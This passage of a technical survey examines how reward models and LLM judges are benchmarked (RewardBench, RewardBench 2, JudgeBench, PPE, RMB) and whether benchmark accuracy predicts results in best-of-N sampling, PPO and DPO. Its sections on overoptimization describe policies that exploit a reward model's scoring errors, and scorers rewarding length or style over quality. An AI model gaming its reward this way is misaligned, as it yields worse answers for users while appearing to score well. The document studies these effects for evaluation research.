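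A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A benchmark built this way is therefore a poor guide to how the model that wrote its answers compares with other judges.

JudgeBench mostly measures whether a judge can solve the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Solving and judging accuracy differ more within individual subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the programming problems but judged only 59.5% of those pairs correctly, while in mathematics it was better at judging (75.0%) than at solving (58.9%).

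### How RewardBench 2 makes its rejected responses

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, whereas RewardBench took its prompts from public test sets. Every domain except Ties uses the one-against-three format.

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some natural and some deliberate | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
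| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a full or partial refusal | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The construction method, without a check of every response |
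| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | Manual check |

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were trained from, so in most domains they drew responses from many models. But for precise instruction following, they took all four responses to a prompt from the same model. Otherwise a scorer might have to compare a poor response that obeys the constraint with a good one that breaks it, and it isn't clear which should score higher.

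The Ties domain uses prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The scorer must rank every correct colour above every wrong answer. It also gets credit if the score gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This penalises a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green".

In the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, every chosen response refuses at least part of the request and every rejected response complies, so a scorer could do very well by always preferring refusals, without judging which requests are harmful. The original RewardBench guards against this shortcut with 250 prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. On those prompts, Qwen1.5 14B Chat preferred the right response only 41.6% of the time, compared with 80–93% on prompts that call for a refusal.

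### Accounting for the 20-point drop

Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. They published scores on both benchmarks for 17 reward models they had trained, including three they had deliberately trained on data with reversed labels. The other 14 averaged 82.9% on RewardBench and 63.8% on RewardBench 2.

The earlier formula for one right option against three wrong ones gives a rough estimate of how far these scores would fall if only the format had changed. In the table, "format alone" is the formula's result for each group's average RewardBench score.

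| Reward models | RewardBench | Format alone | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with lower RewardBench scores | 79.9% | 61% | 60.6% |
| Five with higher RewardBench scores | 88.4% | 75% | 69.4% |

For the nine lower-scoring models, the format could explain the entire drop. For the other five, it could explain about 13 of the 19 points, leaving about 6 for harder negatives, new prompts and everything else.

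This estimate probably overstates the format's effect, because scores fall less when some comparisons are harder than others. RewardBench 2's average also includes the Ties domain, which has its own scoring rule.

Without the formula's assumptions, a score of 69.4% against three rivals is compatible with any pairwise accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8%. The five stronger models averaged 88.4% on RewardBench, which is within that range, so their overall scores don't even prove that RewardBench 2's negatives are harder. Separate results for each of the three comparisons would show whether they are.

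Scores for individual domains give better evidence of hard negatives than the average does. One 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.9% on Focus but only 38.8% on precise instruction following. By the same formula, 38.8% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 64%. The negatives in that domain are clearly hard, but the average hides this because it includes much easier domains.

The effect of new prompts is harder to estimate, because nobody has used the same method to make responses to both old and new prompts. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench.

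Judges may also score lower because they lack guidance on which standard to apply. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without written guidance for each domain. They generated the guidance automatically from 100 labelled examples per domain and tested the judge on the rest.

| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, without Ties | Safety domain of RewardBench 2 |
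|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 89.7% | 68.3% | 68.0% |
| With written guidance | 93.8% | 86.8% | 96.4% |

The guidance cut the difference between the two benchmarks from 21 points to 7 without changing the model, the format or the test responses. The gain might come from better judging or from learning the benchmark's conventions. The 28-point rise in Safety could reflect a simple rule, such as preferring the more cautious response, or clearer criteria for what to refuse.

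### Scores in 2026

RewardBench is close to saturated. With guidance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets 99.0% on its Reasoning section and 95.9% on Chat, so these sections leave little room to compare good judges. LLMBar's natural set was already close to saturated in 2023, when GPT-4 got 96% with the best prompt.

RewardBench 2 is more uneven across domains. The top reward model in Malik and colleagues' published table already scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guidance scores 76.1% on precise instruction following and 84.7% on mathematics. These two domains now separate strong judges better than Focus or Safety does.

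On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% and got all 42 programming pairs right. Models have since become much better at such problems, and judging accuracy on this benchmark follows problem-solving ability, so today's best judges probably score well above 80.9%.

Pairs that include images have been harder. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of expert-labelled pairs that mix text and images, top judges such as GPT-5 scored 66–75%, while humans scored over 90%.

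### Guessing the label without judging quality

A low score on a new benchmark can have many causes, so some researchers test for shortcuts directly. They hide information a scorer should need, such as the question, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the exact wording.

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja audited TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and showed that simple rules could pick out many of the correct multiple-choice answers from the options alone. The options therefore contain clues to the label, but a particular language model may have got its score by knowing the facts, without using those clues.

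The paper introducing RewardMATH, another 2024 benchmark, pointed out a similar weakness in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Humans wrote the chosen solutions and a language model wrote the rejected ones, so a scorer could do well by recognising human writing. These 447 pairs count for half of the Reasoning score.

The other half consists of code pairs, in which the two programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so authorship is little help. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on Reasoning overall, so it must have scored at least 94.6% on the code half. It can therefore do well without relying on authorship, although it may have seen similar examples in training. If a model has a lower Reasoning score, we can't tell from the combined score whether it relied on authorship in mathematics.

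### Training on the first part of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), Qi, Qiu and colleagues studied how much of each response a reward model needs. They cut every chosen and rejected response in a training set to the same fraction of its length, trained a small reward model on the shortened responses, and tested it on RewardBench.

| Share of each response kept | Skywork training pairs | RLHFlow training pairs |
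|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| 33% | – | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | – |

Removing the second half of every response did not lower accuracy, and with the RLHFlow pairs it raised accuracy by 6 points. The removed text apparently contained little that this reward model could use on RewardBench, and some of it may have been noise.

An early signal isn't necessarily a shortcut, though. In the researchers' example, a prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and each response gives its answer in the first sentence, so a scorer can judge the answer from that sentence alone. The opening can also show whether a response refuses, or whether it answers the right question.

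The experiment also leaves length as a possible clue. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, keeping 40% of each leaves 160 and 80, so the first is still twice as long. Cutting both to the same number of tokens would come closer to removing this clue.

Relying on the early signal is risky even if the signal is real. Mathematical solutions and factual explanations often go wrong near the end, as several of the rejected cricket explanations in RewardBench 2's Factuality domain do. A reward model that has learned mainly from openings may miss such errors, and a benchmark whose pairs differ in their first few sentences won't reveal the problem.

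### Rewriting the text without changing its meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered benchmark inputs in ways that should not change the correct ranking, such as by paraphrasing them. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy even after small changes, and some fell well below chance.

A drop like this shows that the original score depended on details of the text that don't affect quality. The cause could be overfitting to familiar benchmark examples or a general sensitivity to wording, and the test doesn't show which. Where accuracy fell well below chance, the rewrites must also have made the scorer rate the wrong response higher, as richer style did on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

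The researchers then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved its loss of accuracy on rewritten Chat Hard pairs and also helped with other kinds of rewriting. When they used reward models to choose or improve responses, the results obtained with the more robust model won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained with a standard one. Sensitivity to wording therefore seems to have made the responses somewhat worse.

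Passing a paraphrase test is weaker evidence, because a paraphrase usually keeps roughly the same length, order of ideas and choice of content. A scorer that relies on any of those could pass.

### A full audit of Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these checks. It tests whether scorers can recognise what a particular user wants, using 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points the user cared about. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses to each question and was told to cover those points in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one.

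Ma and colleagues first measured word overlap with ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words. The chosen and rejected responses to a question had an overlap of 0.39–0.41. Chosen responses shared more words with the user's list than rejected ones did. For questions about art and entertainment, for example, the scores were 0.317 for chosen responses and 0.179 for rejected ones.

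The first comparison provides little evidence about shortcuts, because two answers to the same question will share many words whatever their style. A score of 0.4 is also possible when one response is always longer or has more lists. The second comparison confirms that the instructions worked.

In a more informative check, the researchers trained two simple classifiers to separate chosen from rejected responses by style alone. One used only how often each response contained 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements, including length and punctuation.

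| Classifier | Art | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Length, punctuation and similar measurements | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Because neither classifier exceeded 65%, Ma and colleagues conclude that style does not reliably reveal the label. But the reward models in the same analysis scored only 59.5–68.0%, and the function-word classifier averaged 63.6%, better than three of the six reward models.

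The classifiers also seem to have labelled responses one at a time, whereas a reward model compares two. If so, and if the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed, comparing the two responses in each pair would raise its accuracy from 63.6% to about 69%, higher than any of the six reward models. The classifiers' success shows that style contains enough information to produce scores like the reward models'. But the classifiers were trained on this benchmark's labels, so their success doesn't show that the reward models used style.

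In the last check, another model paraphrased every response. The average overlap between the two responses fell from 0.404 to 0.344, and the six reward models' accuracies changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points. Their preferences evidently didn't depend on exact wording. However, for three of the models, the original accuracies in this test differ from the main results by 5 points or more, over twice the largest effect of paraphrasing. The small changes are hard to interpret without knowing why these accuracies differ.

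None of the three checks rules out general quality as a clue. This is a serious problem here because human annotators rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. These gaps are small compared with the 3.4-point difference in how well the responses covered the user's points, but a scorer can still get many pairs right by picking the better answer for an average reader.

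In the main tests, the scorers had no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash still averaged 74.6%, so none of the 25 points above chance can come from knowing what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to overlap between personal preferences and generally good answers. When they gave Gemini the user's list, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, which shows that the labels are consistent with the lists. Adding the user's raw question history instead usually lowered accuracy, so most of these scorers could not infer the preferences from it.

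## Whether accuracy predicts how well a scorer works in use

An audit can show that a scorer could have reached its accuracy with a shortcut, but developers mostly want to know whether a more accurate scorer will give better results. Researchers test this by scoring a set of reward models on a benchmark, using each one for best-of-N sampling or to train a policy, and measuring the quality of the resulting responses. They then calculate the correlation between benchmark score and response quality. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rankings. Both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

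### Five tests and their sizes

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used each of ten reward models in turn as the true standard of quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted correct answers to mathematics problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used chatbot users' votes on the trained policies. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 49 kinds of request, used best-of-5 sampling. Malik and colleagues ran the largest test to validate RewardBench 2.

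| Study | Reward models | Use | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 and PPO | Score from another reward model |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 (9 or 10 for PPO) | Best-of-64 and PPO | Correct answers in mathematics |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Labelling pairs for DPO | 12,190 votes |
| Zhou and colleagues | About 8 | Best-of-5 | Public benchmarks |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 (17 for PPO) | Best-of-16 and PPO | Average over seven tasks (nine for PPO) |

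Most of these samples are small. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation reported for RM-Bench is 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but the 0.55 estimate is too imprecise to show that RM-Bench predicts better.

The choice of reward models matters as much as their number. Almost any benchmark can distinguish a terrible reward model from a decent one, so a set that includes both will produce a high correlation between accuracy and performance in use. A set drawn from the top of a leaderboard leaves much less variation to predict.

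### Ten reward models that take turns as the standard

Nobody can measure the true quality of a response exactly, so Wen and colleagues used a reward model's scores in its place. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 public preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the standard, with the other nine treated as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations.

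The researchers measured how often each copy agreed with the standard on RewardBench's pairs. They also used every reward model to pick the best of 1,280 responses to each prompt and, separately, to train a policy with PPO. For each copy they calculated

$$\text{Share of possible gain} = \frac{J_{\text{copy}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{standard}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $J$ is the average score the standard gives to a policy's responses. Suppose the starting policy averages 1, optimizing with the standard raises the average to 3, and optimizing with the copy raises it to 2.5. The copy then achieves 75% of the possible gain.

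Accuracy and this share had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. Despite these correlations, the most accurate copy often didn't produce the best policy. The reciprocal of its policy's rank among the nine averaged 0.633 for best-of-N and 0.517 for PPO, compared with 0.314 for a random choice. The PPO correlation is somewhat uncertain because a later experiment in the same paper gives 0.484 for what appears to be the same setting.

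This design has no false negatives, because the standard defines which response is better. But the copies differ from the standard mainly through random label noise, so the experiment contains few of the systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers, that hard negatives are meant to expose. Wen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels. Accuracy then predicted best-of-N results much less well than it did for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. The reward models trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar to tell apart.

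### From accuracy to overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when raising a reward model's score further no longer improves true quality, or even lowers it. This happens partly because of selection. A response selected for its very high score is probably good, but it has probably also benefited from a scoring error in its favor, so its score tends to be too high. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

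Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy should relate to this effect. As in the earlier noise model, the reward model's errors have standard deviation $s$. True quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each test pair consists of two random responses. The researchers solved the resulting integral numerically, but it has a simple form, with the angle in degrees:

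$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arctan(s/\sigma)}{180^\circ}, \qquad \text{Real share} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

The real share is the fraction of any rise in the reward model's score that is also a rise in true quality. If $s$ equals $\sigma$, accuracy is 75% and the real share is 50%. At 90% accuracy the real share is about 90%, but it falls to 35% at 70% accuracy and 10% at 60%.

A developer can't put a benchmark score into this formula, though, because the formula assumes that the test pairs are random draws from the responses the reward model will choose among. Adding cat-food pairs to a benchmark raises accuracy without changing $s$ or $\sigma$ for the policy's own responses, so the formula would then give a real share that is far too high.

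The formula also leaves out the possibility that optimization lowers quality. With independent noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so optimization may bring little benefit but cannot do harm. In the experiments, stronger best-of-N selection caused almost no decline in quality when the standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the standard was one trained with 15% of labels flipped, quality eventually fell under nearly all the copies, even though some of these had accuracies similar to those in the first case. Independent noise can't explain this decline, but errors that depend on a response's content could, because stronger selection then finds more of the text that the reward model overrates.

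### Which pairs predict best

One result from Wen and colleagues seems at first to be direct evidence in favor of hard negatives. Accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section predicted best-of-N results on Chat prompts better than accuracy on Chat itself did, with a correlation of 0.682 compared with 0.529. For PPO, the correlations were 0.500 and 0.349.

But the researchers sampled new responses for this comparison and kept only RewardBench's prompts, so it did not include LLMBar's adversarial responses. Chat Hard also has more prompts than Chat, which makes accuracy less noisy. Even accuracy on Safety prompts predicted Chat results better than accuracy on Chat prompts did (0.657 for best-of-N). The result therefore provides some evidence about prompts and sample size, but very little about polished wrong answers.

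In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used the standard to rank many responses to each prompt, then drew the chosen and rejected responses from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen response came from the middle and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted them best when the chosen response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle.

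The researchers' explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to rank good responses correctly, while best-of-N is less demanding. This fits the PPO result well but is less convincing for best-of-N, because picking one response out of 1,280 is also demanding. Still, neither result favored pairs from the bottom of the ranking, where both responses are poor.

Which model wrote the responses mattered less. Wen and colleagues tried four, and the one being optimized gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N (0.644) and the highest for PPO (0.648).

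Accuracy predicted results slightly better when it was measured with more responses per prompt. Going from two responses to five, and scoring all ten possible pairs, raised its correlation with best-of-N results from 0.635 to 0.656 and with PPO results from 0.642 to 0.671. The best-of-N correlation also varied less than half as much from one sample of responses to another. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting more per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotator mistakes, the advantage of more responses per prompt quickly shrank for best-of-N and was negligible for PPO.

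### Sixteen ways to build the same mathematics test

Kim and colleagues tested how pairs are constructed more directly than anyone else. They kept the same 500 mathematics problems and 14 reward models, and changed only the responses and the scoring rule. Using mathematics avoids disagreement about which answer is better. Five of the reward models were process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

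The researchers compared each design with a measure they call the degree of overoptimization:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k \lvert f(x) - g(x) \rvert\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

The variable $x$ measures how far best-of-N selection has moved away from the policy's ordinary behavior, up to a limit $k$ set by N = 1,024. The curve $f$ is the gain in true reward when selection uses the true reward, and $g$ is the gain in true reward when selection uses the reward model. The value $\gamma$ can be read as the share of the possible gain that the reward model misses, so a perfect reward model has a $\gamma$ of 0. Despite the name, a reward model that is no better than random choice gets a high value, about 1, even if it never makes responses worse.

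The table shows $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a linear fit on the benchmark score accounts for. The two policies were built on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Scoring rule | $r^2$, Mistral | $r^2$, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite of it | GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
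| GPT-4o's rewrite of it | One, from a mix of models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite of it | Nine, from a mix of models | Must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from a mix of models | Three, from a mix of models | All must beat all | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Accuracy on RewardBench's own mathematics pairs, shown in the first row, was almost useless for predicting $\gamma$. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewrites averaged 407. The rejected solutions were also much longer than the human ones.

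High accuracy on RewardBench pairs can be badly misleading. OpenAssistant's reward model, the smallest at 1.4 billion parameters, got 95.1% of the original pairs right, while Skywork's process reward model got 79.9%. But when each picked the best of 64 answers from the Mistral policy, OpenAssistant's choice was right 26.2% of the time, the worst result of the 14, and Skywork's was right 56.2% of the time, the best. OpenAssistant's model had apparently been choosing the shorter response in the original pairs, since its accuracy fell to 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions. Against rejected responses from a mix of models, it scored 50.6%.

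The published scores also allow a check that doesn't depend on $\gamma$. The $r^2$ between accuracy and success in best-of-64 sampling is 0.03 for the RewardBench pairs and 0.83 for the pairs in the third row. The second figure is still 0.70 without the two process reward models that did far better than the rest.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness. The third row supports a slightly weaker rule. In that row, GPT-4o rewrote every chosen solution but supplied only 3% of the rejected ones, so a scorer could still have guessed most labels from authorship. These reward models evidently didn't rely on that cue enough to spoil the test. A difference spoils the test when some of the tested scorers use it and others don't, as with length in the first row.

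They also recommend taking responses from many models. When all the rejected responses came from one model, $r^2$ for the Mistral policy ranged from 0.50 to 0.75, compared with 0.82 when they came from a mix of models. Different models make different errors, and a reward model that catches one kind may miss another. This may be why the last row, built in the same way as RM-Bench, did poorly, since its nine comparisons restyle one right answer and one wrong one. Keeping only the three comparisons with matching styles gave 0.34, so the style contrasts were not the main problem.

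Increasing the number of rejected responses per problem from one to nine also raised $r^2$ from 0.82 to 0.94 for the Mistral policy. Part of that gain may simply come from having more data on each problem.

The researchers also warn against treating $\gamma$ as the target. The benchmark design that best predicted PPO results had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with those results, while a design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ had only 0.74. They compare this to Goodhart's law and advise using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark, but not designing the benchmark to maximize it. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that the drop is real is weak. The researchers used only ten reward models for PPO with the Mistral policy, and the resulting policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems. The sampling error on each score is about 2 percentage points, so much of the ranking could be noise.

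Kim and colleagues also tested a design with three chosen and three rejected responses from mixed models on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. In both areas, accuracy on this design predicted results better than accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench. RM-Bench accuracy had a strong negative correlation with safety results, but GPT-4o-mini judged those results, which makes them less reliable than a count of correct programs.

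### Votes from chatbot users

Most requests to chatbots have no single right answer, so Frick and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 of these votes. As a baseline, they added a scorer that always picks the longer response. It agreed with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in their training experiment. When people had preferred the shorter response, it agreed with only 6.1% of the votes. PPE also pairs right and wrong answers from the same model to the same question, and on those pairs the scorer averaged 46% accuracy.

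For the training experiment, each of the nine reward models scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the top response, as the chosen one, with a rejected one drawn at random from the ranking. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three models without this training for comparison.

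The nine chatbots' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the usual rating scale, that 44-point gap means the highest-rated chatbot would win 56% of votes against the lowest. The original Llama was rated 1178, and four of the trained chatbots scored slightly below it. Such small differences are hard for any benchmark to predict.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, which makes sense if training exploits whatever a reward model judges badly. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

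The negative correlation shows that RewardBench could no longer rank the leading reward models by 2024. One likely reason is the problem that Kim's group found in the mathematics pairs. The correlation doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score is harmful. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the range of scores was narrow, and some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark.

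PPE's success also depends heavily on two reward models, Athene 70B and Athene 8B, which some of the same researchers had developed. These two took the top two places in both accuracy on votes and final rating. The correlation between overall accuracy and rating, calculated from the published figures, is 0.71 across all nine reward models but only 0.28 without the Athene pair. One of the others, OffsetBias, matched fewer votes than the length rule did but produced the fourth-best chatbot.

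Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in RewardBench with best-of-5 sampling. RewardBench's rankings correlated little with results on helpfulness and safety benchmarks, while RMB's rankings correlated positively. As in the mathematics experiments, lists in which one response had to beat several others generally predicted results better than single pairs did. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and the researchers did not test PPO.

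### Why PPO can reverse the ranking

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through preference training, to generate 16 responses to each prompt, then used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on seven tasks. Factuality was the most predictive domain.

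The conditions favored a high correlation. The reward models ranged from very weak to among the best available. The researchers also chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which answer the reward model picked. A developer with a strong policy and a shortlist of good reward models should expect a lower correlation.

Accuracy predicted performance much less well with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the 17 reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and had been trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a modest level of accuracy, a more accurate reward model brought no visible gain.

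Three more reward models had trained on reversed labels and did badly both on the benchmark and in PPO. The last five had high benchmark scores but came from a different line of models or had trained on different prompts, and the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 58.5. The correlations below, calculated from the published scores, show how much the result depends on which reward models are included.

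| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on reversed labels | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Matched to the policy, normal labels | 9 | 0.72 | −0.25 |

Dropping three reward models that nobody would use changes the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from strongly positive to strongly negative. The −0.25 in the last row is close to meaningless because the nine PPO results barely differ. For best-of-16, the correlation stays positive in every row.

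The clearest comparison is between two reward models with the same training data and settings. One started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the same model the policy started from, and the other from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both starting models come from the same base model but had different later training. The Llama version scored higher on RewardBench 2 (72.9 against 67.9) and in best-of-16 sampling (56.4 against 53.8), but the policy trained with it using PPO scored 54.5, against 60.4 with the Tülu version. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not close this gap. Scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE did not predict the gap either.

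The Llama reward model is evidently good at ranking the starting policy's responses, since the best-of-16 test used those responses. Something must go wrong once PPO begins to change the policy, but the experiment doesn't show what. Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

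The spread of the scores is another thing that accuracy misses. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that results depend on how much a reward model's scores vary among the policy's responses to the same prompt, as well as on accuracy. The reason is visible in the basic equation for this kind of training. If the policy gives response $y$ the probability $p(y)$, then raising the policy's internal score for $y$, which determines that probability, changes the average reward at the rate

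$$p(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose one reward model gives three equally likely answers 1, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy and make the same choice in best-of-N sampling. But the second gives a training signal only a fiftieth as strong.

PPO software often rescales rewards across a batch of prompts. This helps if the scores are close together on every prompt, but not if the reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, because a reward model may clearly distinguish one policy's mistakes but give another's nearly equal scores. Developers therefore have to measure the spread on responses from the policy they plan to train.

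## Whether the rejected response should come from the policy itself

A reward model's accuracy, like the spread of its scores, depends on which policy wrote the responses. This is the main argument for on-policy pairs, in which both responses come from the policy that the reward model will score. In best-of-N sampling and PPO, the reward model scores only that policy's responses. PPO also changes the policy during training, so a fixed set of test pairs resembles the policy's current responses less and less.

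### Ranking responses and writing them

The source of the responses matters even more when the model under test is the chatbot itself. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, separates two kinds of alignment risk. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$ that measures how bad response $y$ is. On-policy risk is the average loss over responses that the model $\pi$ writes, and off-policy risk is the average over responses from a fixed source $q$:

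$$R_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big], \qquad R_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

The two risks differ by at most $2L_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, two language models hardly ever write the same long response word for word, so the distance is usually close to 1 and the bound allows any difference between the risks.

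Razeghi's off-policy risk has the same value for every model because neither the fixed responses nor the loss depends on the model. The result of a preference test does depend on the model, which chooses between two responses, but a model that chooses well can still write bad responses.

Suppose a model is asked what Schrödinger's cat illustrates, and 95% of the time it claims that the experiment proves human minds control matter. The test compares a correct answer, superposition, with a wrong one, entanglement. The model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million and the wrong one a probability of one in ten million, so it ranks the pair correctly but would almost never write either response. Its preference accuracy on this prompt is 100%, even though at least 95% of users who ask this question get a wrong answer.

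DPO can push a model toward this state. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, because the loss still falls if the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may be unlabelled.

### How often tuned models prefer the chosen response

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward instead measures how training reweights the two responses relative to the reference model.

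The two measures can give opposite rankings. Say the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and DPO changes these to −115 and −105. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5 (leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt), so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

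Most of the tuned models that Chen and her co-authors tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. The table gives results on one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm. "Ideal" is the accuracy of a model that optimized its training objective perfectly on the true preferences. This accuracy depends on $\beta$, so the table shows the median over a range of $\beta$ values.

| Model | Per token | Ideal, per token | Whole response | Ideal, whole response |
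|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Length helps explain why the whole-response figures are below 50%. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, and people tend to prefer longer responses. The per-token figures correct for this by dividing each log-probability by the response's length, but models don't sample from these corrected probabilities.

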